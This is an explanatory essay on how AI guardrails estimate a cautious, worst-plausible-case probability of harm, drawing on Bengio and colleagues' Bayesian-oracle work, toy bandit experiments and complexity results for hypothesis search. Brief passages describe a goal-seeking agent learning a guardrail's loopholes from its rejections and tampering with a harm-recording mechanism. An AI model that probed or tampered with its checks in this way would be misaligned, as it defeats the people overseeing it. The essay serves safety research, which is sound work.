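# Finding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis with approximate inference

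## Why a cautious harm estimate requires a search

A cautious harm estimate is a probability that a safety check computes before an AI system's proposed action goes ahead. The check considers all the accounts of the world that the evidence still supports, finds the one that gives the action the highest probability of causing harm, and reports that probability. If it is low, the action is probably safe whichever account is correct. The idea is part of AI safety research that tries to give mathematical guarantees for individual actions when they are taken, as a supplement to testing a system in advance. The main practical difficulty is finding the most pessimistic account, because there may be far too many accounts to go through.

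*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the reasoning with a committee of wise people. Each member holds a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee has to judge whether an action would cause harm. It could average the members' probabilities, which works as long as the majority happens to agree with the correct member. But suppose nine members put the risk at 1% and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, about a ninth of the true figure. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate, it cannot understate the risk, even without knowing who is right, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

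### Hypotheses, weights and a valve

Real committee members are not equally wise, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory by its plausibility. In the statistical version a *hypothesis*, τ, takes the place of a member. It is a complete account of how the data arise that also gives a probability of harm for each action; some of the papers say "theory" for the same thing. Its *prior*, P(τ), is its plausibility before any data. Its *posterior*, P(τ|D), is its plausibility after the data D, and Bayes' rule gives it as

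P(τ|D) = P(τ) · P(D|τ) ÷ (the sum of P(τ′) · P(D|τ′) over all hypotheses τ′)

where P(D|τ) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. *Predicted harm*, h(τ,x), is the probability of harm that hypothesis τ assigns to an action and its context, together called x.

Suppose a control program at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. The evidence is a month-long log in which the pressure gauge reads normal. Three hypotheses with invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic.

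| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the log, relative to the top row | Posterior | Predicted harm if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge works and the pressure is normal | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| The gauge reads slightly low | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1% |
| The gauge has jammed and the pressure is high | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 60% |

The *posterior average harm* is the sum of the predicted harms, each weighted by its hypothesis's posterior, and comes to about 1.9%. The *cautious bound* is the largest predicted harm among hypotheses whose posterior is at least α, a chosen plausibility cut. When α is 0.01, all three rows qualify and the bound is 60%. A *guardrail* blocks an action whose estimated harm exceeds some limit C. If C is 5%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the valve open, but one that uses the cautious bound keeps it shut.

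The argument that the bound covers the true risk assumes that the true hypothesis had positive prior weight. The bound can also be far too cautious, since a single far-fetched hypothesis that remains in the plausible set is enough to block a harmless action.

### Where the proposal comes from

Bengio set out the idea in February 2024, in his essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He worried that an AI could be confidently wrong. The usual ways of training a neural network tend to settle on one explanation that fits the data and neglect the others. More data of the same kind may never show which explanation is right, because even unlimited passive observation can leave several causal models consistent with the data. For example, if conditions in a pipe are steady, another year of normal readings would not distinguish a jammed gauge from a working one. The essay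 proposes that an AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm.

The paper with the committee followed in August 2024 and turned this rule into theorems. Bengio and colleagues published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2025, and the abstract describes the main results as involving "searching for cautious but plausible hypotheses". By then, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) had made the guardrail part of a larger design. It proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own, and listed guarding other AI systems among its uses. The guardrail would raise a warning if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation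 of the safety rules. An average can be used for the first condition, but the second depends on the committee's most worried member and so requires a search.

To build the system, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts its funding from the Canadian and German governments at C$300 million. The work is unfinished, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that the mathematics probably would not apply to early versions, which would be scrappy and would not meet all its conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's formal safety case, which concerns hidden goals in the predictor.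 It excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation, and failing to find an alarming hypothesis is usually a mistake of this kind.

### Why nobody can write out the list

With three hypotheses, you can find the largest predicted harm by looking down a column. The experiment in the 2024 paper was nearly as easy, because each hypothesis was a string of ten binary digits. That makes 1,024 hypotheses, and a computer can update the weight of each one exactly.

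The hypotheses in Bengio's essay are computer programs. As an example of a prior, he suggests giving a program that takes L bits to write down a weight proportional to 2^−L, which favors shorter explanations. Each extra bit halves the weight but doubles the number of possible strings. There are more than 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and the essay sets no limit on length. The number of possible causal models, diagrams that show which variable acts directly on which, also grows quickly. Ten variables permit about 4 × 10^18 diagrams, even with no loops allowed.

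The list of plausible hypotheses is short, because posterior weights add up to one and so at most a hundred hypotheses can have 1% or more each. But we don't know in advance which ones they are, and finding a hypothesis's weight requires working out how well it accounts for the data, which can also take a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this in the Scientist AI proposal with the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet, given rain, is easy to calculate, but the probability of rain, given wet grass, requires a sum over snow, sleet, sprinklers and anything else that might have wetted it.

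The search also has to start over for each action. The hypothesis that makes opening the valve look dangerous may be unrelated to the one that makes leaving it shut look dangerous, such as a blocked relief pipe. The optimization therefore has to happen at run-time, before the action can be taken, which is partly why Bengio and colleagues list the efficient search for a cautious theory among their open problems.

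Statisticians have two standard substitutes for a complete list. *Monte Carlo sampling* replaces it with random draws. If a program can draw hypotheses about in proportion to their posterior weights, a thousand draws will usually give a decent estimate of the posterior average harm. A common way to get such draws, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starts from some hypothesis, proposes a small change to it, and accepts or rejects the change using only the ratio of the two versions' weights, so the impossible sum in Bayes' rule cancels out. After enough steps, the chain has visited each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior. This may take a very large number of steps, because clusters of good hypotheses can lie far apart with only poor ones in between, and a chain that moves by small changes seldom crosses from one cluster to another.

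In *amortized inference*, engineers train a neural network once to generate hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each later query then takes little more computation than running the network. The Scientist AI proposal favours this method because it is fast and because the network may learn regularities that let it generate good hypotheses it never saw in training. More computation can also improve the approximation without new data about the world. The proposal acknowledges, though, that as of early 2025 researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories with fairly short descriptions.

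### What an empty search shows

Both substitutes examine some hypotheses and skip the rest. For the cautious bound, what this means depends heavily on what turns up.

Suppose the search finds the hypothesis that the gauge is jammed. This hypothesis is plausible and its predicted harm is 60%, so the cautious bound is at least 60%, and searching longer cannot lower it below that. This conclusion requires confirming that the hypothesis is plausible, but checking a hypothesis is generally much easier than finding it.

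Now suppose the search reaches only the two milder hypotheses. That shows the bound is at least 1%, but it could be much higher, and in the example the correct figure is still 60%. A search that finds no hypothesis with a high harm estimate supports a verdict of "safe" only if it covered every plausible hypothesis, or if a separate argument accounts for the ones it missed.

An incomplete search can therefore match or underestimate the cautious bound but never overestimate it, because the largest predicted harm among the hypotheses examined cannot exceed the largest among all the plausible ones. An average estimated from fair random draws is too high on some queries and too low on others, so its errors tend to cancel over many queries. The errors of an incomplete search do not cancel, because they all make the action look safer than the cautious bound would.

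If an operator halves the search time, the guardrail will approve at least as many actions as before and probably more. In his essay, Bengio hopes for guarantees that converge to an exact upper bound on risk as computing power grows. When the search works by sampling, the estimate approaches that bound from below, so it may be too low at any point before the limit. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's post announcing the 2024 paper, describes a similar weakness in safety testing. A test that catches bad behaviour shows that something needs fixing, but a dangerous system may still pass and remain in use.

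The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges the extent of this problem by comparing the training of a hypothesis generator to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each spot is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The person can use known ranges to infer where others are likely to be, and may get lucky, but can't be sure of having found every mountain without standing on every spot.

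The omissions also may not be harmless accidents. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes how a separately trained, goal-seeking system might use a guardrail's past rejections to learn where its loopholes are. Training that rewards approval will reward actions that pass because the search missed something as well as actions that pass because they are safe.

Bengio gives two grounds for trusting a search that finds no plausible hypothesis predicting harm above the threshold. One is a mathematical proof that no such hypothesis exists. The other is a search heuristic so good that its failure to find one "inspires confidence that none exist". Unlike a proof, a heuristic could still miss one, so this confidence is justified only to the extent that there is evidence that the heuristic seldom misses the hypotheses that matter.

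## Three versions of the quantity to be found

How often a search misses the hypotheses that matter depends on what it is meant to find. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove three upper limits on the true probability of harm, and each gives the search a different target. In the valve example, the jammed gauge is the hypothesis to find in all three versions, so the choice hardly matters. Five hypotheses, again with invented numbers, are enough to make the targets differ.

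| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted harm | Posterior × predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The last column shows each hypothesis's contribution to the posterior average harm, and the contributions add up to 0.037. A is sixty times as plausible as E but contributes less. The true hypothesis, τ*, is whichever one generates the data, and a bound is sound if it is at least h(τ*,x).

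### The harm predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product

The simplest target, Proposition 3.3 in the paper, uses the last column to select a hypothesis and then returns the harm which that hypothesis predicts:

τ̃ = the hypothesis that maximizes P(τ|D) · h(τ,x)

reported bound = h(τ̃,x)

D has the largest product, so the reported bound is D's own prediction, 0.30. The posterior affects only which hypothesis is selected, so the bound is not lowered to account for D being unlikely.

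The guarantee applies to independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, where each observation comes from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. After some number of observations, N, the reported bound is always at least the true probability of harm. By then, the true hypothesis is the most plausible one, so any other hypothesis with a larger product must predict a higher probability of harm.

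The proposition shows that N exists but gives no way to calculate it, so an operator can't tell whether the system has passed it. Bengio and colleagues do describe how fast the true hypothesis typically gains on a rival. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true hypothesis's posterior to the rival's, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two hypotheses predict the data. If the true hypothesis starts with a sixteenth of the rival's weight and the divergence is 0.05, it needs about 55 observations to catch up. With a divergence of 0.0005 it needs about 5,500, and with a divergence of zero it never catches up.

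The proposition assumes that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of data, which rules out zero divergence. But a cautious estimate is needed most when hypotheses do predict the same data, as with the jammed gauge under steady pressure. If E were true and A to D all predicted the same observations as E, the posteriors in the table would never change, and the rule would keep giving 0.30 for an action whose real risk is 0.90.

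This target is convenient for a search because the sum in Bayes' rule cancels out when a program compares two candidates, as it does in MCMC.

The target is also unstable, though. If E's posterior were 0.014 instead of 0.010, its product would exceed D's and the bound would jump from 0.30 to 0.90. An incomplete search can give a bound that is too high or too low. A search that has found everything except D gives 0.90, which falls to 0.30 once it finds D. A search that has found only A, B and C gives 0.01, because A has the largest product of the three. The cautious bound, by contrast, never falls as a search finds additional plausible hypotheses.

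### The largest product, scaled up

An AI system's data are rarely i.i.d., if only because its actions affect what it observes next. For this setting, Bengio and colleagues start from a weaker result, Proposition 4.2, by which the true hypothesis seldom loses most of its weight. For any failure probability δ, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 5%, for example, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.005. Only misleading evidence can push it that low, and the true hypothesis seldom generates evidence that misleading.

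Nothing much stronger is true in general. Suppose the true hypothesis has a small prior and assigns a particular first observation a 5% chance, while its only rival assigns it a 100% chance, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, as it will one time in twenty, the true hypothesis permanently loses about 95% of its weight.

Proposition 4.3 turns this fact into a limit on harm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

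h(τ*,x) ≤ [the supremum over all τ of P(τ|D) · h(τ,x)] ÷ [δ · P(τ*)]

The supremum is the largest product or, if an infinite list has no largest one, the lowest number that none of the products exceeds. The inequality holds for all times and all actions at once, so the 5% chance of failure covers the system's whole working life and does not accumulate from query to query. The inequality also holds when some hypotheses predict identical data.

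The drawback is a much looser bound. The largest product in the table is 0.012, so the bound is 0.24 if δ·P(τ*) is 0.05 and 0.60 if it is 0.02. With the prior of 0.1 and the δ of 5% from above, δ·P(τ*) is 0.005 and the bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper labels the result "weak" and warns of this problem.

Realistic priors make it far worse. Under the prior that Bengio suggests for computer programs, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior weight of roughly 2^−100. With δ at 5%, the divisor is about 4 × 10^−32, so the bound is informative only if every product is smaller than that. The divisor depends on P(τ*), which nobody knows, so an engineer would have to assume a lower limit for it, for instance by assuming a maximum length in bits for the true hypothesis.

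This target is nevertheless close to the original proposal. Bengio's February 2024 essay suggests searching for a hypothesis whose joint probability with harm (the product in the table) exceeds a threshold, and rejecting the action if the search finds one. The essay doesn't specify the threshold, but Proposition 4.3 gives one, because the scaled bound exceeds a guardrail's limit C exactly when the largest product exceeds C·δ·P(τ*). The choice of threshold greatly affects which hypotheses can block the action. With a threshold of 0.01, D is enough to block it but E alone is not, even though E gives harm a 90% probability. With C at 5% and δ·P(τ*) at 0.005, the threshold is 0.00025, and even A is enough, though it gives harm only a 1% probability.

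A near miss in the search affects the scaled product less than the other two targets. With δ·P(τ*) at 0.02, a search that misses D and finds E gives a bound of 0.45 instead of 0.60, which is a quarter too low but not a sudden jump. The posterior average harm is the sum of all the products, so no single product can exceed it, and dividing it by the same factor also gives a valid upper limit.

### The largest harm in a plausible set

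Proposition 4.5 comes closest to the cautious bound. The hypotheses are ranked from most to least plausible, and a hypothesis is kept if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The reported bound is the largest predicted harm among the kept hypotheses. For example, D has 0.04 out of a running total of 0.99, or about 4%, and E has 0.01 out of 1.00, or 1%.

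| α | Hypotheses kept | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | A, B | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | A, B, C, D | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.90 |

If α is smaller than δ·P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm does not exceed the reported bound, again for all times and actions at once. This holds even if the data are not i.i.d. and several hypotheses predict the same observations.

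This guarantee doesn't need the running totals. The proof of Proposition 4.4, which establishes that the true hypothesis is in the set, first uses the fact that the true hypothesis's posterior probably never falls below δ·P(τ*), and so never below α. The true hypothesis is therefore among those with a posterior of at least α. The proof's second step is that every such hypothesis is also in the paper's set, because a running total of probabilities never exceeds 1. The simpler rule, {τ : P(τ|D) ≥ α}, which also defines the cautious bound, therefore carries the same guarantee. It gives the smaller of the two sets, so its bound is never higher than the paper's and is sometimes lower.

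The two rules keep the same hypotheses for each α in the table, but they differ substantially when no hypothesis stands out. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses have a posterior of 0.001 each and α is 0.01. The simple rule keeps none of them, while the paper's rule keeps the first hundred in a ranking whose order is arbitrary because all the posteriors are equal. An empty set is arguably more useful here. It shows that either α was too high for the guarantee to apply or the guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, has failed, and a guardrail can respond by blocking the action.

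That exception has a probability of at most δ, but the requirement on α is hard to satisfy. For 95% confidence with α at 0.01, the true hypothesis must have a prior above 0.2, and at most four hypotheses can have one that high. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, α has to be below about 4 × 10^−32. The simple rule could then keep as many as 2.5 × 10^31 hypotheses, whereas at α = 0.01 the list is short enough to make the cautious bound look manageable. A larger α may still work, since the true hypothesis often gains weight as data arrive, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

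Even so, the plausible set is a better target than the scaled product in one respect: if α equals δ·P(τ*), the set's bound is never higher. This is because any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α has a predicted harm no greater than its product divided by α. When α is 0.02, the bound is 0.30 from the set and 0.60 from the scaled product. When α is 0.005, the bounds are 0.90 and a meaningless 2.4. Bengio and colleagues also prefer the set to the largest product for choosing a "paranoid" theory.

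They give an example in which keeping several hypotheses matters. Under one hypothesis, a certain variable shows when harm has *occurred*, and under another, it shows when a mechanism has *recorded* harm. While the recording mechanism works, the data cannot distinguish the two, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. For a small enough α, both very probably remain in the set. If tampering with the mechanism is harmful under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

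Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set, whether with Monte Carlo methods or a trained network, is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone. The example suggests that this is because the maximum can depend entirely on a hypothesis with 1% of the weight, which a good approximation of the posterior can miss. If a sampler never produces E but is otherwise perfect, its probabilities are nearly right and it gives an average harm of 0.028 instead of 0.037, but the reported bound at α = 0.01 falls from 0.90 to 0.30.

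LawZero's current design does not use any of these targets. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety case, the guardrail compares the predictor's probability of harm if the system releases an answer with its probability of harm if the system withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a trigger threshold. (The paper calls this threshold α, but it is unrelated to the plausibility cut.) The predictor approximates posterior averages, so a hypothesis like E would affect the decision only through its small share of the average.

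### If the true hypothesis is not on the list

All three guarantees assume that the list of hypotheses is countable and that the true one has a positive prior. Without the second assumption, even a perfect search can fail. The paper illustrates this with coins. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any prior weight are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Ten more heads than tails make the first hypothesis about 4,800 times as plausible as the second, and ten more tails than heads do the reverse. A fair coin will repeatedly produce both situations, so the posterior never settles. If the two hypotheses disagree about harm, the reported bound can keep switching between their predictions, and both may be wrong.

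*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on an online forum, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. Confirming that the list contains the truth would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is roughly what the guarantee was meant to establish. The objection is strong against a list that engineers have written for a particular domain, but weaker against a prior over all computer programs, which gives some weight to any process a program can describe, so nobody has to check each domain. But a broader prior leaves less weight for the true hypothesis, so α has to be lower, and much of the difficulty moves from the assumption to the search.

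The note also says that there is no approximately correct fallback. This goes a little too far for the posterior itself. As Bengio and colleagues point out, with i.i.d. data the weight can still concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth. But the objection seems right for harm, because a hypothesis can predict gauge readings very well and still be badly wrong about what happens when the valve opens.

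### The exploding-bandit experiment

The paper tests two of the targets on a small *bandit*, which in machine learning is a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts. This one has ten arms, each with a known string of ten binary features. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its string and the hidden string have a 1. Individual payouts have a variance of 1 around that average.

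If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, and an arm whose average equals the limit explodes on half of all pulls. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent favors arms it expects to pay well, given what it has learned, but a guardrail can block any arm whose estimated risk of explosion exceeds C. If the guardrail blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

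Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails:

- one that uses the harm predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product;
- one that uses the largest harm in the plausible set, for various values of α;
- one that uses the posterior average harm;
- a "cheating" one that knows the hidden string and uses the true probability.

The guarantee for the first of these did not apply. The agent's choices depend on earlier payouts, so the data are not i.i.d. Two different hidden strings can also predict the same rewards for every arm.

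The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths at low values of C. At C = 0.1 it had many, even with perfect knowledge, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. With a 10% risk on each pull, 25 pulls give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guardrail that used the average had no deaths at low C. At higher values it had frequent deaths, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.

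Results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent eventually died so early that it earned less. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were low, even at the higher values of C. With α between these extremes, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α.

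At the first pull, all 1,024 strings have the same weight. If α is below 1/1,024, the set contains all of them. For each arm, it then includes a string that matches the arm's features exactly and so gives that arm the highest possible average reward. As a result, many arms look explosive. If the guardrail forbids them all, the episode ends before the agent has gathered any evidence that might have shown some of them not to be explosive. If α is 0.1, the paper's rule keeps only ten of the strings, and the tie-breaking order decides which ten.

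The guarantee is also of no use in the middle range of α, where the settings were neither reckless nor paralyzing. It requires α to be below δ/1,024, or about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. Once α is above 1/1,024, the guaranteed minimum frequency of a sound bound is negative, so the guarantee is vacuous.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, and Bengio and colleagues measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least the true probability. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. A guardrail's estimate can therefore be a valid upper bound most of the time and still be too low for the actions that are most important to block.

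With only 1,024 strings, the program could read each maximum off the complete list, so these failures occurred even though the search was perfect. On the forum where Bengio's announcement of the paper appeared, a co-author described the work as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle it assumes is probably the hard part.

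## What it costs to find a rare hypothesis

Suppose a sampler draws independently and picks each hypothesis with exactly its posterior probability. Real samplers fall short of this, but the assumption separates the effect of rarity from the effect of sampler errors. Hypothesis E in the five-row example has a posterior probability of 0.01, so 100 draws all miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. When they do, the guardrail would report a bound of 0.30 or less, although the cautious bound at α = 0.01 is 0.90.

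In general, n draws all miss a hypothesis of weight p with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). At most 1/α hypotheses can have a weight of α or more, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most (1/α) · e^(−αn). Setting this equal to a tolerable failure probability, η, gives

n = ln(1/(αη)) ÷ α

When α and η are both 0.01, this comes to 921 draws. A single query needs only the most alarming of the plausible hypotheses, and 459 draws are enough to find it with 99% probability. The larger number is needed for a complete list, which the guardrail can reuse for every proposed action until new data change the posterior. The guardrail still has to work out what each listed hypothesis predicts for each action.

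| Posterior weight | Draws to find one such hypothesis (99%) | Draws to find all with at least this weight (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (hypothesis D) | 113 | 196 |
| 0.01 (hypothesis E) | 459 | 921 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 11,500 |
| 10^−6 | 4.6 million | 18 million |
| 4 × 10^−32 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 1.9 × 10^33 |

Greater confidence requires few extra draws, but finding rarer hypotheses requires many more. The δ in the theorems covers the system's whole working life, whereas η is a fresh risk every time the system draws a new list. Keeping the total risk at 1% over a million lists therefore requires an η of 10^−8. At α = 0.01, that raises the number of draws only from 921 to about 2,300. Reducing α by a factor of a million instead raises the number to 2.3 billion.

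### What the guarantee demands

For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, the guarantee holds only if the cut is below about 4 × 10^−32 (the last row of the table). A sampler would work well with a cut of 0.01, but at a billion draws a second, it would take about 60 million billion years to find everything above the smaller cut.

Sampling is also the wrong method at this extreme. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, so if examining a string takes as long as making a draw, a program could examine all of them in less than a hundredth of the time sampling would take. Sampling is slower because it keeps drawing the same few heavily weighted hypotheses instead of examining each string once.

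These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the true hypothesis usually ends up with far more weight. With i.i.d. data and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05 nats per observation, about 1,400 observations offset a handicap of 100 bits (69 nats), even against a rival that started with nearly all the prior weight. If no other rival has much weight left by then, a few draws would probably find the true hypothesis.

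The exception is a rival that makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, because data can't favor one over the other. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and such a rival takes 90. The true hypothesis can then never have more than about 0.1% of the weight, however much data arrives, and finding it takes thousands of draws. With a gap of 20 bits, it takes millions. So for a perfect sampler with plenty of data, the total length of the true hypothesis matters less than how much longer it is than the shortest hypothesis that fits equally well. The gap may well be large in the cases that matter for safety, where the dangerous hypothesis adds a hidden fault to an otherwise ordinary explanation.

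An operator cannot directly check that the true hypothesis is well above the minimum, because that would require knowing which hypothesis is true. A posterior that has settled on a few hypotheses looks the same whether the true one is among them or misleading early evidence has excluded it. Bengio expects the set of plausible hypotheses to shrink as data accumulate, generally at an exponential rate, but says the computation may remain intractable because the initial space of hypotheses is infinite.

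### Searching by optimization

An optimizer can start from a poor candidate and improve it step by step, rather than relying on a rare hypothesis turning up by chance. A hypothesis with a weight of 10^−32 may be only a few dozen good steps away. Computer scientists have closely studied whether such steps exist in general for Bayesian networks.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. At the chemical plant, the variables might include whether the gauge has jammed, whether the relief pipe is blocked and whether the pressure is high. A complete assignment gives every variable a value, and its probability is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. The *most probable explanation* is the complete assignment with the highest probability among those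 that agree with the observations. With 100 unobserved yes-or-no variables, there are 2^100 candidates.

Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found it in time polynomial in the size of the network would also solve many other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, explains why by turning a logical formula into a network. Each yes-or-no statement in the formula becomes a coin flip, each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable, and the observation is that the whole formula came out true. An assignment that violates the formula then has probability zero, and one that satisfies it has a positive probability. An algorithm that finds the most probable explanation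 can therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, which was the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

Already having a good candidate doesn't help in general. Kwisthout's survey includes proofs that finding a better explanation than a given one is NP-hard, and that deciding whether a given explanation is the best is hard in a corresponding sense. The plausibility cut α adds a further difficulty because it applies to the posterior. Deciding whether any explanation has a joint probability with the evidence above a threshold is NP-complete, but deciding whether any has a posterior above a threshold is complete for PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder. The difference arises because computing the posterior requires dividing by the total probability of the evidence, which is the troublesome sum in Bayes' rule.

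### Why the maximum is harder than the average

*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) studies a harder problem that is closer to the guardrail's. Someone diagnosing a faulty machine wants the most probable combination of broken and working parts. The signals between the parts are also unknown but of no interest, so the program has to choose values for the parts and sum over the signals. Finding the hypothesis with the largest product P(τ|D) · h(τ,x) is a task of the same form. The guardrail has to choose a hypothesis, treating harm as an observation and summing over all the ways events could unfold.

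This problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, there are exponentially many candidates, and scoring even one can require summing exponentially many terms. Park and Darwiche also prove that approximating the best score within any factor is NP-hard. For some networks, the best score is positive if a formula has a solution and zero if it doesn't, so an approximation within any factor would have to distinguish the two cases. Deciding whether any hypothesis allows harm, as a guardrail must, requires the same distinction.

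In a *polytree*, a network in which at most one path connects any two variables, an algorithm can score a candidate in time proportional to the size of the network, but finding the best candidate is still NP-complete. So for some networks, a guardrail could quickly compute the posterior average harm exactly but have no efficient general method for finding the largest product. This gives some support to Bengio and colleagues' remark that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

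Averages are also hard to compute in general. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed margin or a ratio. Under standard assumptions, the problem remains hard even if an algorithm can use random numbers and occasionally fail. The result also rules out a fast perfect sampler for arbitrary networks, because the frequency of an event in a few hundred fair draws would give such an approximation.

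In 1997, Dagum and Luby found an exception. A randomized algorithm can approximate these probabilities efficiently if no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the values of its direct causes. Park and Darwiche add that the number of observations must be limited. Huggins concludes that determinism is the obstacle. This is a problem for modelling a chemical plant, where a shut valve lets nothing through. The exception doesn't extend to the search for a maximum, which remains NP^PP-complete even with no observations and with every probability in the network as close to one half as you like.

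### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results concern worst cases. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm is right about every network, but one could still be right about nearly every network an engineer will encounter. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) likewise argues that worst-case intractability "does not invalidate research on techniques for minimizing inference runtime".

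Park and Darwiche tested their methods on thousands of random networks with 100 variables each, looking for the most probable combination of values for up to 25 of them. The networks were small enough to check the results against an exact algorithm. Their best method chose starting values one variable at a time, then repeatedly changed a single variable, always moving to the best combination it had not yet visited. With at most 150 evaluations, it found the exact optimum in 96% to 100% of networks, depending on how they were generated. A common shortcut, finding the most probable assignment to all the variables and reading off the ones of interest, was right in as few as 10%. It can fail because a combination of values may be probable overall even if no single complete assignment containing it is.

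The starting point mattered a lot in the networks where every variable with a cause was a deterministic function of its causes. From a random start, the same kind of search found the optimum in 18% of one set of these networks and 2% of another. When hill climbing got stuck elsewhere, the optimum was often two or three moves away.

Park and Darwiche could not compute the exact answer for the real-world networks in their study, so they could only compare the methods with one another. If every method had missed the same optimum, the results would not have shown it. A guardrail operator would normally have no exact answer to check against either. The operator's queries are also unlike a random sample if they come from an agent that has learned which actions the guardrail allows.

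Another reason to doubt that these success rates would carry over is that the searches were for the *most probable* explanation, and a high probability helps make an explanation easy to find. In *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations*, Kwisthout considers four kinds of approximate answer: an explanation almost as probable as the best, one that resembles it, one that ranks near it, or one that is usually the best but occasionally wrong. All four are intractable in general. For the fourth, he suggests, without a full proof, that simple sampling can succeed even in a densely connected network if the best explanation has a high probability. A cautious search can't count on that condition, because it often has to find a hypothesis like E, which has a posterior of 1%.

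### When hypotheses vary continuously

So far, each hypothesis has had its own weight. But many scientific models have parameters that vary continuously, such as the rate of a reaction or the size of a leak. The posterior is then usually a density, and each exact value has probability zero, so any positive α excludes them all. Bengio and colleagues note that their proof that the posterior converges on the truth fails for such uncountable sets. For these sets, statisticians study whether the posterior concentrates in a neighborhood of the truth.

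An engineer can search over regions of parameter space, but the posterior weight of each region depends on the grid. With ten intervals per parameter, a model with 14 parameters has 10^14 cells. Halving every interval divides the weight of a typical cell by 2^14, or about 16,000, so a minimum weight that keeps the cell containing the true parameter values on the coarse grid may exclude it on the finer one. A coarse cell can also contain both harmless and dangerous parameter values, so the bound has to use the highest predicted harm anywhere in the cell, which requires another search.

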